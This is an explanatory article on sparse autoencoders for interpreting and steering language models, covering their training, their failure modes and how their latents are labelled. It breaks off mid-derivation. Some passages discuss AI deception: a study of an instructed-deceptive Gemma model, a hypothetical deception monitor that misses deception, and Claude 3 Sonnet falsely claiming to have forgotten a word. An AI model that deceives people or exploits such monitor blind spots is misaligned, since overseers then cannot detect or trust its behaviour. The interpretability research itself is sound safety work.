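# Sparse autoencoders for steering language models, and whether the features they find are the ones a model uses

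## Activations, directions and what it means for a model to use a feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the activations of a finished language model, which are the numbers the model computes between its input and output text. The SAE rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few components from a very large set, and people can often identify what a component represents, such as errors in code or neuroscience. Increasing or removing a component while the model runs changes what the model writes, and researchers call this steering.

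People specify how a network learns but not what it learns, so a finished model comes without a list of the concepts inside it (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). An SAE produces a candidate list, but it is a second network with its own training objective, so its features could describe the model's activations quite well without matching the variables the model computes with.

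### The residual stream and its neurons

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. Almost every current model is a transformer, which gives each token its own vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back, so at any depth the vector equals the token's original vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. This running total is called the residual stream. A lot of later work relies on the description of this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

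A layer has two stages. An attention stage brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of neurons, processes each token's vector separately. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and applies a simple nonlinear function to it, often the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds it to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

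An activation is the vector a model holds at one layer for one token. In the residual stream, it has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Multiplying each entry by a weight and adding the results gives a dot product, which measures how far the activation extends in the direction of the weights. A layer "reads" a direction when it computes this dot product.

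The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which sets the neurons apart from all other directions in the MLP's space. The residual stream has no such special directions. If we rotated its whole space, and rotated every weight matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So while a single neuron might mean something by itself, there is little reason to expect the 300th entry of the residual stream to.

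### Concepts as directions

If single entries of the stream carry no meaning, something else has to. The linear representation hypothesis proposes directions: a model represents a concept such as sentiment or grammatical number by how far the activation extends along one particular line. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) writes the idea out for an activation $h$ as

$$h = b + \sum_{j} \alpha_j v_j$$

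where $b$ is a constant vector, each $v_j$ is a direction of length one that stands for a concept, and $\alpha_j$ is the amount of that concept present. If the directions are close to perpendicular, two operations follow at once. The dot product of $h - b$ with $v_j$ gives an estimate of how much of the concept is there. To set the amount to some other value, one adds the difference times $v_j$ to the activation. So the same vector serves to measure a concept and to change it, which is why the hypothesis appeals so much to people who want to steer.

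*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect models to represent concepts as directions. A neuron computes a dot product of its input and its weights, so it can detect a concept represented as a direction in a single step. If the concept were represented in a more complicated way, the model would need several layers to process it first.

The evidence that models represent features as directions is decent but patchy. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) starts with word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" resembles the step from "man" to "woman". One set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on an early test but under 30% on a larger one. The survey also discusses a model of the board game Othello. Researchers trained simple linear readouts on the model's activations to tell which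 squares held black pieces and which held white, and got 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy reached 99% when they asked instead which pieces belonged to the player about to move. The model did represent the board linearly, but by player rather than by color, which was the description the researchers had tried first.

Some concepts need more than one dimension. In two language models, for example, the days of the week lie on a circle. This rules out the strong form of the hypothesis, which says that every feature has its own line. The weak form says only that some features do, and Lee and colleagues object that it is nearly impossible to refute. They also list dozens of papers, including many on SAEs, that assume the hypothesis to justify a linear tool.

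### More concepts than dimensions

A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly has to represent far more concepts than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, it could do this by using directions that are only almost perpendicular, because the number of these that fit grows exponentially with $n$. The overlap between directions causes interference, which means that a measurement along one direction also picks up a little of every active concept whose direction overlaps with it.

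*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example in which three concepts are stored in two dimensions, as directions at 120 degrees to one another. If one concept is present with strength $t$ and the others are absent, the reading along its own direction is $t$, and the reading along each of the others is $-t/2$. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the recovery is exact. If all three concepts are equally present, however, the vectors cancel to zero, and no procedure could distinguish that state from one in which all three are absent. The scheme therefore works well when concepts are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active and so they are rarely active together.

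Small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. In the toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues gave a network two dimensions in which to store five features. When the features were active most of the time, it stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs with opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues said it is unclear how far this carries over to real networks, but real transformers are certainly short of room. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a 50-layer model, a hundred neurons have written to the stream for every dimension.

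Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition would explain such neurons, because a layer that holds more concepts than it has neurons cannot give each concept its own neuron. On that view, the right units to study are directions that span many neurons rather than individual neurons.

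Neurons can respond to several concepts without superposition. If two concepts each have their own neuron, rotating the arrangement by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both concepts, but the concepts' directions remain perpendicular and nothing is in superposition. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways to get mixed neurons without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe another, in which a network with one on-off neuron predicts four equally common patterns that never occur together. Its loss is lower when the neuron fires for two of the patterns (about 0.7) than when it fires for only one (about 0.8), so training favours the mixture. The case against using neurons as units of analysis has also weakened recently, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*,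 found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features.

Moving from neurons to directions created the problem that SAEs address, because directions, unlike neurons, have to be found. Researchers fit an SAE after the model has been trained and leave the model's weights unchanged, so the fitting can discover structure but cannot make the model rely on it. The alternative is to build named concepts into the model during training, so that it has to compute with them from the start.

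Many papers use "feature" both for what an SAE learns and for what it is supposed to find. Here, a latent is a unit that an SAE has learned, and a model feature is a variable the model itself computes with, whether or not any SAE finds it. Bricken and colleagues raised the question of how the two relate in 2023, asking whether models are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They said they were agnostic, but leaned towards thinking that features have some existence beyond a single model, because similar features appeared in different models.

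### What counts as use

Someone who says that a direction "represents" deception might have any of these claims in mind:

1. A simple readout along the direction shows whether the concept is present.
2. Pushing the activation along the direction changes the output.
3. Removing the direction's contribution changes the output on ordinary inputs.
4. The model's later layers read that direction, and not merely something correlated with it.

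From here on, "the model uses a direction" means the claim about its later layers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar criterion from philosophy, proposed by Harding, on which an activation pattern represents a property only if the system uses the information in the pattern to perform the task. Shi and colleagues use a finer, six-level scale. At the lower end, a feature's value can be recovered from the activation. Near the top, an intervention has to change behaviour "through the claimed pathway", and at the very top, the account has to predict the results of interventions that were not used to construct it. Use, as defined here, belongs at the upper end. The other three claims can all be true of a direction that the model does not use.

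Readability is the weakest of them, because an activation can carry information that no later layer needs. Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, and linear probes, which are classifiers that read one direction, will find it whether or not the model uses it. Elazar and colleagues showed this in 2021 with a test described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026). They deleted the direction from which a probe decodes a property and checked whether the model's performance dropped. How well a probe had decoded a property was a poor guide to how much the model needed it. The mismatch can go both ways. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in image models that count objects, the final-layer vectors of the objects reveal the count accurately but have no influence on the answer.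 In the middle layers, the object vectors do influence the answer, but probes can barely read the count from them.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between what can be decoded from a language model's activations and what affects its answers. The researchers instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Google, to respond deceptively to factual statements, and took a probe that detects truthfulness from its activations. They then ranked 16,384 SAE latents by how closely each one's direction aligns with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to each one. Only two latents were in the top sixteen of both rankings. Removing sixteen latents that ranked high in both flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for sixteen that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1% for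 random ones. When the researchers ranked latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference shrank (12% against 8.5%), but the order stayed the same. The latents most aligned with the probe therefore had some effect on the model's answers, but alignment was a poor guide to which latents mattered most.

Pushing and removing can mislead too, though this is less obvious because both change the output and so look like direct evidence of cause. An online note on whether SAEs recover the model's own features gives a hypothetical example. A model plays the strategy games Civilization and Risk, and an SAE trained on its activations finds a direction that people label "strategic deception". The model has no such variable. Its deceptive moves come from a variable for power dynamics, and in these two games the instances of deception happen to cluster along a line of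 their own.

In an example with invented numbers, the activation has two entries. The first tracks power dynamics and is the only one a later neuron uses. The second tracks something else that is common in these games. The SAE's direction is (0.6, 0.8), so it includes both. A deceptive move produces the activation (2, 1).

- Reading along the SAE's direction gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the direction detects deception.
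- Pushing by 10 units along it turns the activation into (8, 9). The neuron's input rises from 2 to 8, and the model's behaviour shifts.
- Removing the direction's contribution leaves (0.8, −0.6). The neuron's input falls from 2 to 0.8, and the behaviour shifts again.

The SAE's direction passes all three tests, but the neuron does not read it. Suppose the model deceives somebody outside the two games, with the activation (2, −1.5). The neuron receives the same input of 2 as before, and the deception goes ahead. The reading along the SAE's direction is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, so anyone using that direction as a monitor would miss the deception, which is the failure described in the note. A test for use would have caught the problem earlier. If we change the activation in a way that alters the reading along the SAE's direction but not the first entry, the neuron's output does not change.

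Steering experiments are directly relevant to the claim about pushing, and some researchers have drawn further conclusions from them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and changed its output by fixing single latents at extreme values, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They called the results "compelling evidence" that their interpretations of the latents match how the model uses them. Their argument has some force, because they had labelled each latent only from texts on which it was active and then steered in contexts where it was inactive. There was no particular reason to expect a wrong label to predict what the model wrote. But the imaginary "strategic deception" direction could also pass that test, because a hard enough push along it drives the neuron that matters, and the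 bridge latent had to be set to ten times its highest natural value. In the abstract, they acknowledge that they lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether the latents faithfully capture the model's computations.

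## How a sparse autoencoder is trained

An SAE is trained to reconstruct a language model's activations accurately while using only a few latents for each token. Researchers don't give it a list of concepts to look for, and in the standard procedure the model's later layers don't affect what it learns.

### Collecting the activations

Researchers first choose a place in the model, most often the residual stream after one layer. They run a large amount of text through the model and save the activation at that place for every token. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe the process most fully in *Gemma Scope*, for which they trained more than 400 SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models. They used the kind of text Google trains such models on and skipped the special tokens that mark the start and end of a document. They then shuffled the activations in buckets of about a million to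 mix tokens from different documents.

Saving eight billion activations from one place in the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model takes about 100 tebibytes of disk. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that storing them for 10 to 100 days still costs at least ten times less than running the model again.

The next step is to normalise the activations, which can be orders of magnitude longer at one layer than at another. Without this, training settings that suit one layer would fail at the other. Lieberum and colleagues divide all activations from a given place in the model by a single number, chosen so that their average squared length is one. The same settings then work more or less everywhere.

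### Encoding, decoding and the loss

The SAE's first half, the encoder, gives every latent a value. For an activation $x$, the value of latent $i$ is

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where $e_i$ is the latent's reading vector and $b_i$ is a learned constant. If $b_i$ is negative, the activation has to extend some distance along $e_i$ before the latent becomes active at all. The second half, the decoder, adds up the latents' writing vectors $d_i$ in proportion to these values:

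$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $c$ is another learned constant, and the vectors $d_i$ make up the dictionary. The formula has the same form as the sum in the linear representation hypothesis, so an SAE is a direct attempt to fit that sum to data. An SAE has many more latents than the activation has entries. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 latents for activations with 2,304 entries.

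The loss measures how badly the SAE is doing. Templeton and colleagues used this version for Claude 3 Sonnet, averaged over the training data:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' values, weighted by $\lambda$. Researchers want to keep L0, the number of active latents, low, but L0 changes only in jumps, so the training algorithm can't use it to determine which way to adjust a weight. They penalize the sum instead because it changes smoothly.

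The penalty multiplies each value by the length of its writing vector, $\|d_i\|$. Without this factor, training could keep halving all the values and doubling the length of all the writing vectors, which would halve the penalty each time without changing the reconstruction. With the factor, the two changes cancel and the penalty stays the same. Lieberum and colleagues instead rescale every writing vector to length one after each update.

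In each update, the training algorithm computes how the loss changes with each of the SAE's weights, then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. Lieberum and colleagues used 4,096 activations per update, so their smallest SAEs, trained on four billion activations each, went through about a million updates. They raised $\lambda$ gradually from zero over the first 10,000 updates.

### A worked example

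Take an activation with two entries, (3, 4), and an SAE with three latents. Their writing vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length one. There are two simple ways to rebuild the activation exactly:

- The first two latents, at 3 and 4, give 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 4). The L1 cost is 3 + 4 = 7.
- The third latent alone, at 5, gives 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The L1 cost is 5.

The squared error is zero both times, so training favours the combined direction.

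Suppose the language model computes with two separate variables, one along each axis. The combined direction then matches neither of them but still lowers the loss. Whether a real dictionary would include a latent for this direction depends on how often the two variables are active together and in what proportions. The latent reconstructs the activation (3, 0) poorly, since its closest approximation is 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.08, 1.44). If the model frequently produces activations near (3, 4), however, the latent lowers the loss each time. The same reduction in loss leads to absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a more general one should cover. If the model instead had a single variable along (0.6, 0.8), the combined latent would be correct, but the loss on (3, 4) would be the same.

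### Shrinkage, and ways to avoid it

The L1 penalty also distorts the latents' values. With the third latent at some value $a$, the loss in the example is $(5-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is lowest at $a = 5 - \lambda/2$. If $\lambda$ is 1, the best value is 4.5 instead of the true 5. Lowering the value adds a little reconstruction error but reduces the penalty by more, so every active latent comes out too weak, an effect researchers call shrinkage.

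*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a related problem with the ReLU. Suppose that interference from other concepts produces readings of up to 1 along a latent's direction even when its own concept is absent. To keep the latent inactive then, its constant has to be −1. But this also lowers genuine readings by 1, so a reading of 5 comes out as 4. Multiplying the output by 1.25 would restore the 5, but a reading of 3 would become 2.5 and a reading of 9 would become 10. No single threshold works well both for determining whether the latent is active and as the zero point for measuring how active it is, so Gated SAEs use separate parts for the two tasks.

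Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used a TopK SAE in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. It keeps the $k$ latents with the largest values for each token and sets all the others to zero. This makes the L1 penalty unnecessary, so the loss is just the squared error. Researchers can also choose L0 directly instead of searching for the $\lambda$ that produces it.

To test whether this prevented shrinkage, Gao and colleagues held fixed each trained SAE's dictionary and its choice of active latents, then searched for the latent values that gave the best reconstruction. These values were on average higher than the encoder's for SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty, as expected from shrinkage, but not for TopK SAEs.

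Dropping the L1 penalty changes which solutions training favours. With $k = 2$, a TopK SAE can rebuild (3, 4) with zero loss from either one latent or two. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes the same ambiguity in real models. An SAE can rebuild a strong component of the activation with one latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose other parts cancel out. The L1 penalty is lower for the single latent, but the TopK loss is the same for both. In practice, the $k$ active latents have to represent many concepts, so the combined direction in the example still has an advantage when $k$ is too small for all of them, because it uses only one latent.

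TopK gives every token exactly $k$ latents, however much or little there is to represent, which Gao and colleagues list as a limitation. They also found that their SAEs overfit to $k$. When they allowed a trained SAE somewhat more latents than it had used in training, the reconstruction improved slightly, but with many more it became substantially worse. Training on two values of $k$ at once fixed this but slightly reduced accuracy at the original $k$.

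BatchTopK relaxes the rule by selecting the largest values across a whole batch. For a batch of 4,096 tokens with an average of 64 latents each, it keeps the 262,144 largest values, so one token might get 20 latents and another 150. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection.

JumpReLU SAEs, from *Jumping Ahead* (2024), learn a separate threshold for each latent from the start. A reading below the threshold becomes zero, and a reading above it passes through unchanged. The loss penalises the number of active latents directly, which removes shrinkage and lets the number vary from token to token. However, a tiny change in a threshold almost never changes which latents are active, so the exact gradient for the threshold is zero. L1 was attractive because it avoids this problem. *Jumping Ahead* instead uses an approximate gradient whenever a reading falls within a narrow window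 around the threshold. Lieberum and colleagues found that a wide window gives sparse but less accurate SAEs, and that the thresholds fail to train when the window is very narrow.

If the penalty is on the number of active latents, the penalties for the two reconstructions of (3, 4) are 1 and 2 instead of 5 and 7, so the combined direction still has the lower penalty. None of the methods described so far was designed to change that. They make the values more accurate or the sparsity more flexible, and their inventors compared them mainly by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0. By that measure, Gao and colleagues found TopK the best of the methods they tried, while Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU as a slight improvement on the alternatives.

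Matryoshka SAEs address a different fault, called splitting. When researchers enlarge a dictionary, a latent for a broad concept often splits into several narrower ones. A small SAE might have one latent for mathematics, and a large one might have latents for algebra, geometry and statistics but none for mathematics in general. A Matryoshka SAE puts its latents in a fixed order and computes the reconstruction error several times, first using only a short initial segment of the dictionary, then longer ones, and finally all of it. The early latents have to give a decent reconstruction by themselves, which pushes them towards broad concepts, and the later ones can add detail without replacing them.

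*Gemma Scope 2*, a technical paper by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), lists whether Matryoshka training helps with splitting as an open problem. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page on the same SAEs nevertheless promotes the method as a way to detect more useful concepts and "resolve flaws".

### Dead latents

A latent that is never active is called dead. It contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so training to reduce the reconstruction error does not change it, and it usually stays inactive permanently.

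Templeton and colleagues had this problem in 2024 when they trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. But about 2% of the latents in the smallest SAE, 35% in the second and 65% in the largest were never active over a sample of ten million tokens. The largest SAE had only about four times as many latents that were active at least once as the second (roughly 12 million against 2.7 million), although it was eight times the size.

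Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no countermeasures. They reduced this to 7%, even in an SAE with 16 million latents, by making two changes. They started each latent with its reading vector equal to its writing vector, and they added a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the other latents miss, which gives the dead ones a signal to learn from again. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which describes SAEs from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses the same extra loss and reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of them. The 65% death rate in the largest Sonnet SAE therefore came from the training method used at the time, and later methods have mostly fixed the problem.

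### Scale and cost

Training a modest SAE takes little compute. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of theirs on 500 million tokens in about 12 hours on a single GPU. Large dictionaries, large models and covering every layer require much more.

Templeton and colleagues found that the loss falls as a power law as the compute budget grows. The best number of latents for a given budget grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. They used these curves to plan their largest run, though they acknowledged that the loss is only a proxy for the quality of a dictionary, which nobody can measure directly. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. They also compared models of different sizes from the same series and found that larger models need larger SAEs to reach the same error, so a larger model increases the compute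 needed both to produce the activations and to train the SAE.

Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at every layer of two Gemma 2 models, at three places within each layer. The suite has more than 30 million latents, many of which probably overlap. It required 20 pebibytes of stored activations and over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) gives the computation as about 15% of that used to train the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The successor suite covers all sizes of Gemma 3 and includes related tools, such as networks that imitate what an MLP layer computes. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that this suite took about 110 petabytes of storage and has over a trillion trained parameters, and describes it as the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab.

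In 2026 two groups at Alibaba did similar work on the company's Qwen models. *Qwen-Scope* covers seven of them and uses Alibaba's private training data. Some of the seven have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses public text, and its models had already learned to follow instructions, which makes them closer to the ones people use.

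| SAEs | Language models | Layers | Latents per SAE | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | one | 1M, 4M and 34M | ReLU with L1 |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | one | up to 16M | TopK |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2B to 27B | all in 2B and 9B, three in 27B | 16K to 1M | JumpReLU |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | all | 16K to 1M | JumpReLU, Matryoshka |
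| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7B to 35B | all | 32K to 128K | TopK |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B | all in 1.7B and 4B, nine in 8B | 16K and 65K | JumpReLU |

The interpretability company Goodfire has worked on much larger models, though without covering every layer. Its *Under the hood of a reasoning model* announced two open SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes an SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. Most of the work on that SAE was collecting the activations. At 100 tokens per second, three billion tokens would take about a year. Goodfire modified the software that normally serves such models to users and reached 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight processors. Ten such machines can finish the job in six hours, and the activations fill about 33 terabytes.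 So a language model's size no longer rules out training an SAE on it, at least at a single layer.

DeepMind was one of the main developers of SAEs, but *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team behind the suite has given fundamental research on them a lower priority. McDougall and colleagues write that they are more excited about using SAEs on practical problems, such as debugging strange behaviour in models, than about new SAE designs.

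### What the reconstruction leaves out

No SAE rebuilds activations perfectly. The usual measure is explained variance:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always guessing the mean. At 65%, as in the weakest case for Claude 3 Sonnet, about a third of the variation is missing from the latents' account of the activation.

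Some of the missing part comes from errors in the latents' values. When Gao and colleagues kept the same latents active and searched for better values, the reconstruction improved noticeably, even for TopK SAEs. Some of it is concepts the dictionary has no latent for, since wider SAEs capture features that narrower ones miss altogether. But adding latents may not remove all the error. Gao and colleagues fitted curves of error against dictionary size, and the fit was much better when the curves included a floor below which the error does not fall. They suggested that activations may contain other structure, or unstructured noise, that a sparse sum of directions represents badly.

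Engels and colleagues (2025), cited by Delisle and Tan, found that much of an SAE's reconstruction error can be predicted linearly from the activation. The error is unlikely to be only noise, so the SAE is systematically leaving out some information, which could include variables the model needs.

A high explained variance can also hide a large error. In many models, early layers write a few enormous values, called massive activations, into the residual stream. These values can be nearly the same whatever the text, and they can put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. An SAE rebuilds that direction almost perfectly and gets a high score, even if it rebuilds the rest poorly. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, which is about 890 times the unexplained share of the total.

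Leaving out the first token of each text, where massive activations often occur, solves the problem in some models. In Llama-3.1-8B it cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. Delisle and Tan instead remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This reduced the remaining error by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 5% in the other models they tested, so much of that error has another cause.

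A low error doesn't prove that a dictionary is good either. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could keep a separate one for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent per token, but reveal nothing about the model. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, SAEs with decent explained variance missed most of the features that the researchers had put into the artificial data.

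### How much performance the model loses

Explained variance treats all errors of the same size alike, but a small part of the activation may matter much more to the model than a large one. A more direct test replaces the activation with its reconstruction while the model runs and measures how much worse it predicts the next token. The two measures can give different results. In He and colleagues' SAEs, allowing more active latents barely changed the explained variance but generally improved the model's predictions. For Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues found similar unexplained variance at all three places within a layer, but replacing the residual stream did more damage than replacing the output of an attention or MLP stage. They suspect this is because everything the earlier layers have computed must pass through the residual stream, while a single stage adds only a small part of it. In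 the Qwen models that He and colleagues studied, however, the attention outputs were the most sensitive to replacement.

Researchers often reported the damage as "loss recovered", which compares the reconstruction with deleting the activation. In an invented example, a model's prediction loss is 2.0. It rises to 12.0 if all the activations at one layer are set to zero, and to 2.2 if the SAE's reconstruction replaces them, so the SAE has recovered 9.8 of the 10 points, or 98%. But setting the whole residual stream to zero wrecks the model, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. The remaining gap of 0.2 may be large, because a language model's loss falls slowly with training, and a gap of that size can correspond to a tenfold difference in computation.

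Gao and colleagues therefore estimated how much training compute a model would need to predict text as well as GPT-4 does with the SAE in place. For their SAE with 16 million latents, it was 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on the older measure.

The 10% figure could reflect many small inaccuracies or a few large omissions, so it does not show that the SAE missed nine-tenths of GPT-4's concepts. It is also a result for one SAE from 2024, and the later Gemma and Qwen papers report the rise in loss without converting it into an equivalent amount of computation. Still, the figure covers only one layer, and replacing the activations at several layers at once could degrade the model more. Even with one layer replaced, the model is noticeably weaker, so these latents alone do not fully explain GPT-4's behaviour.

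One way to reduce the damage is to include it in the training objective. After ordinary training, McDougall and colleagues trained a few of their SAEs for a short extra phase, in which the loss also included the difference between the model's predictions with and without the reconstruction. In this phase the training signal passes back through the model's later layers, which ordinary SAE training does not use, so an error that changes the predictions increases the loss more than one of the same size that does not. The aim is to learn latents that matter for the model's predictions.

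## Turning a learned direction into a control

Training produces a dictionary of numbered latents without names. To steer with it, researchers work out what the latents respond to, then choose one and the value to set it to. While the model runs, they change the activation at each token so that the latent has that value, and the later layers continue from the changed activation.

### Labelling the latents

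A person can label a latent by reading texts on which it is active. If it is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", it probably relates to mathematics. Doing this by hand is feasible for a hundred latents but impractical for 16,384, so researchers use another language model to label them.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source system for labelling SAE latents. They ran ten million tokens through a model and its SAE and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their activation values listed, and asked it to describe the pattern briefly. They estimate that labelling a million latents this way costs $200.

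A latent's label depends on which excerpts the labelling model gets. When Paulo and colleagues showed it only the strongest activations, the labels were concise and fitted those examples well but missed many of the weaker ones. Sampling from the whole range covered more cases but made some labels too broad to be informative. Templeton and colleagues saw a similar difference in Claude 3 Sonnet, where the Golden Gate Bridge latent is most active on references to the bridge and weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. They also had trouble measuring how reliably a latent is active on text that fits its label.

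A newer method doesn't need the excerpts once it is set up. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inserts a latent's writing vector into a language model's activations and fine-tunes the model's later layers to describe the latent in words. The fine-tuned model can label latents it was not trained on, including those from separately trained dictionaries.

### Scoring a label

A label is a hypothesis about when a latent is active, so researchers test whether a language model can predict the latent's activity from the label. In simulation scoring, this scoring model predicts the latent's value at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Simulation takes a lot of compute, and Paulo and colleagues introduced several tests that take less. In detection, the scoring model predicts whether an excerpt activates the latent. In fuzzing, it is given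 an excerpt with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens fit the label.

Fuzzing scores for 100,000 latents cost about $680 with Llama 70B, compared with at least $3,600 for simulation. They also had the highest rank correlation with people's ratings of 81 labels, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

A scoring model can do well on fuzzing without using the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 latents of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a website where people browse and steer with SAE latents. The software marked an average of 1.9 tokens per excerpt where the latent was active and 3.6 where it was inactive and the tokens had to be chosen arbitrarily. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the label and counts the marks. Given the number of marks on the inactive excerpts, the rule scored 0.969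 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, while language models that had the label scored 0.838. A version that inferred this number scored 0.902 on 500 new latents, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

The language models probably weren't counting marks, since the one Chen tested scored the same without the cue. Labels also carry information. On ordinary excerpts without such cues, another scoring model's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it got the right labels and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled them. Still, a fuzzing score of 0.84 is weak evidence that a label is good, although Chen did not find that published rankings of latents or dictionaries are wrong.

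Some latents may have no good label. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) diagnosed the labels of 16,384 latents from one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Three interpretability researchers each gave a final verdict on roughly a hundred latents by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest. An estimated 45–51% of latents had a good label. The experts attributed most of the other cases to the latent itself, because its activating texts had no coherent pattern. The percentages are rough, because the classifier agreed with a more careful set of judgments much less than the experts did.

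The experts also found problems that scoring each latent separately would miss. One latent was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own latent. The second latent's label was accurate, so an expert could tell that the boundary between the two was arbitrary only by comparing them. Somebody who steered with either latent would be controlling an odd fragment of a concept.

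### Choosing a latent

Once latents are labelled, one can search for a concept by name. Templeton and colleagues often ran a prompt or two instead and looked at which latents were active. In one case they asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it falsely replied that it had. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When they set this latent to twice its highest natural value, the model revealed the word and replied that it could not forget.

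Researchers who steer models with SAEs value them mainly because they can find concepts the researchers might not have thought to look for, such as "internal conflict". The usual alternative is to collect texts with and without a concept, average the model's activations for each group, and use the difference as a steering vector. That requires someone to name the concept first.

### The clamping formula

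To fix a latent at a chosen value, Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and whatever the reconstruction missed. With $\epsilon$ for the missing part and the same notation as for training, the activation is

$$x = c + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j + \epsilon$$

They then replace the value of one latent, $f_i(x)$, with a number $\alpha$ and leave everything else alone, including the error:

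$$x' = c + \alpha\, d_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j(x)\, d_j + \epsilon$$

Subtracting the first line from the second removes all the terms they have in common, so

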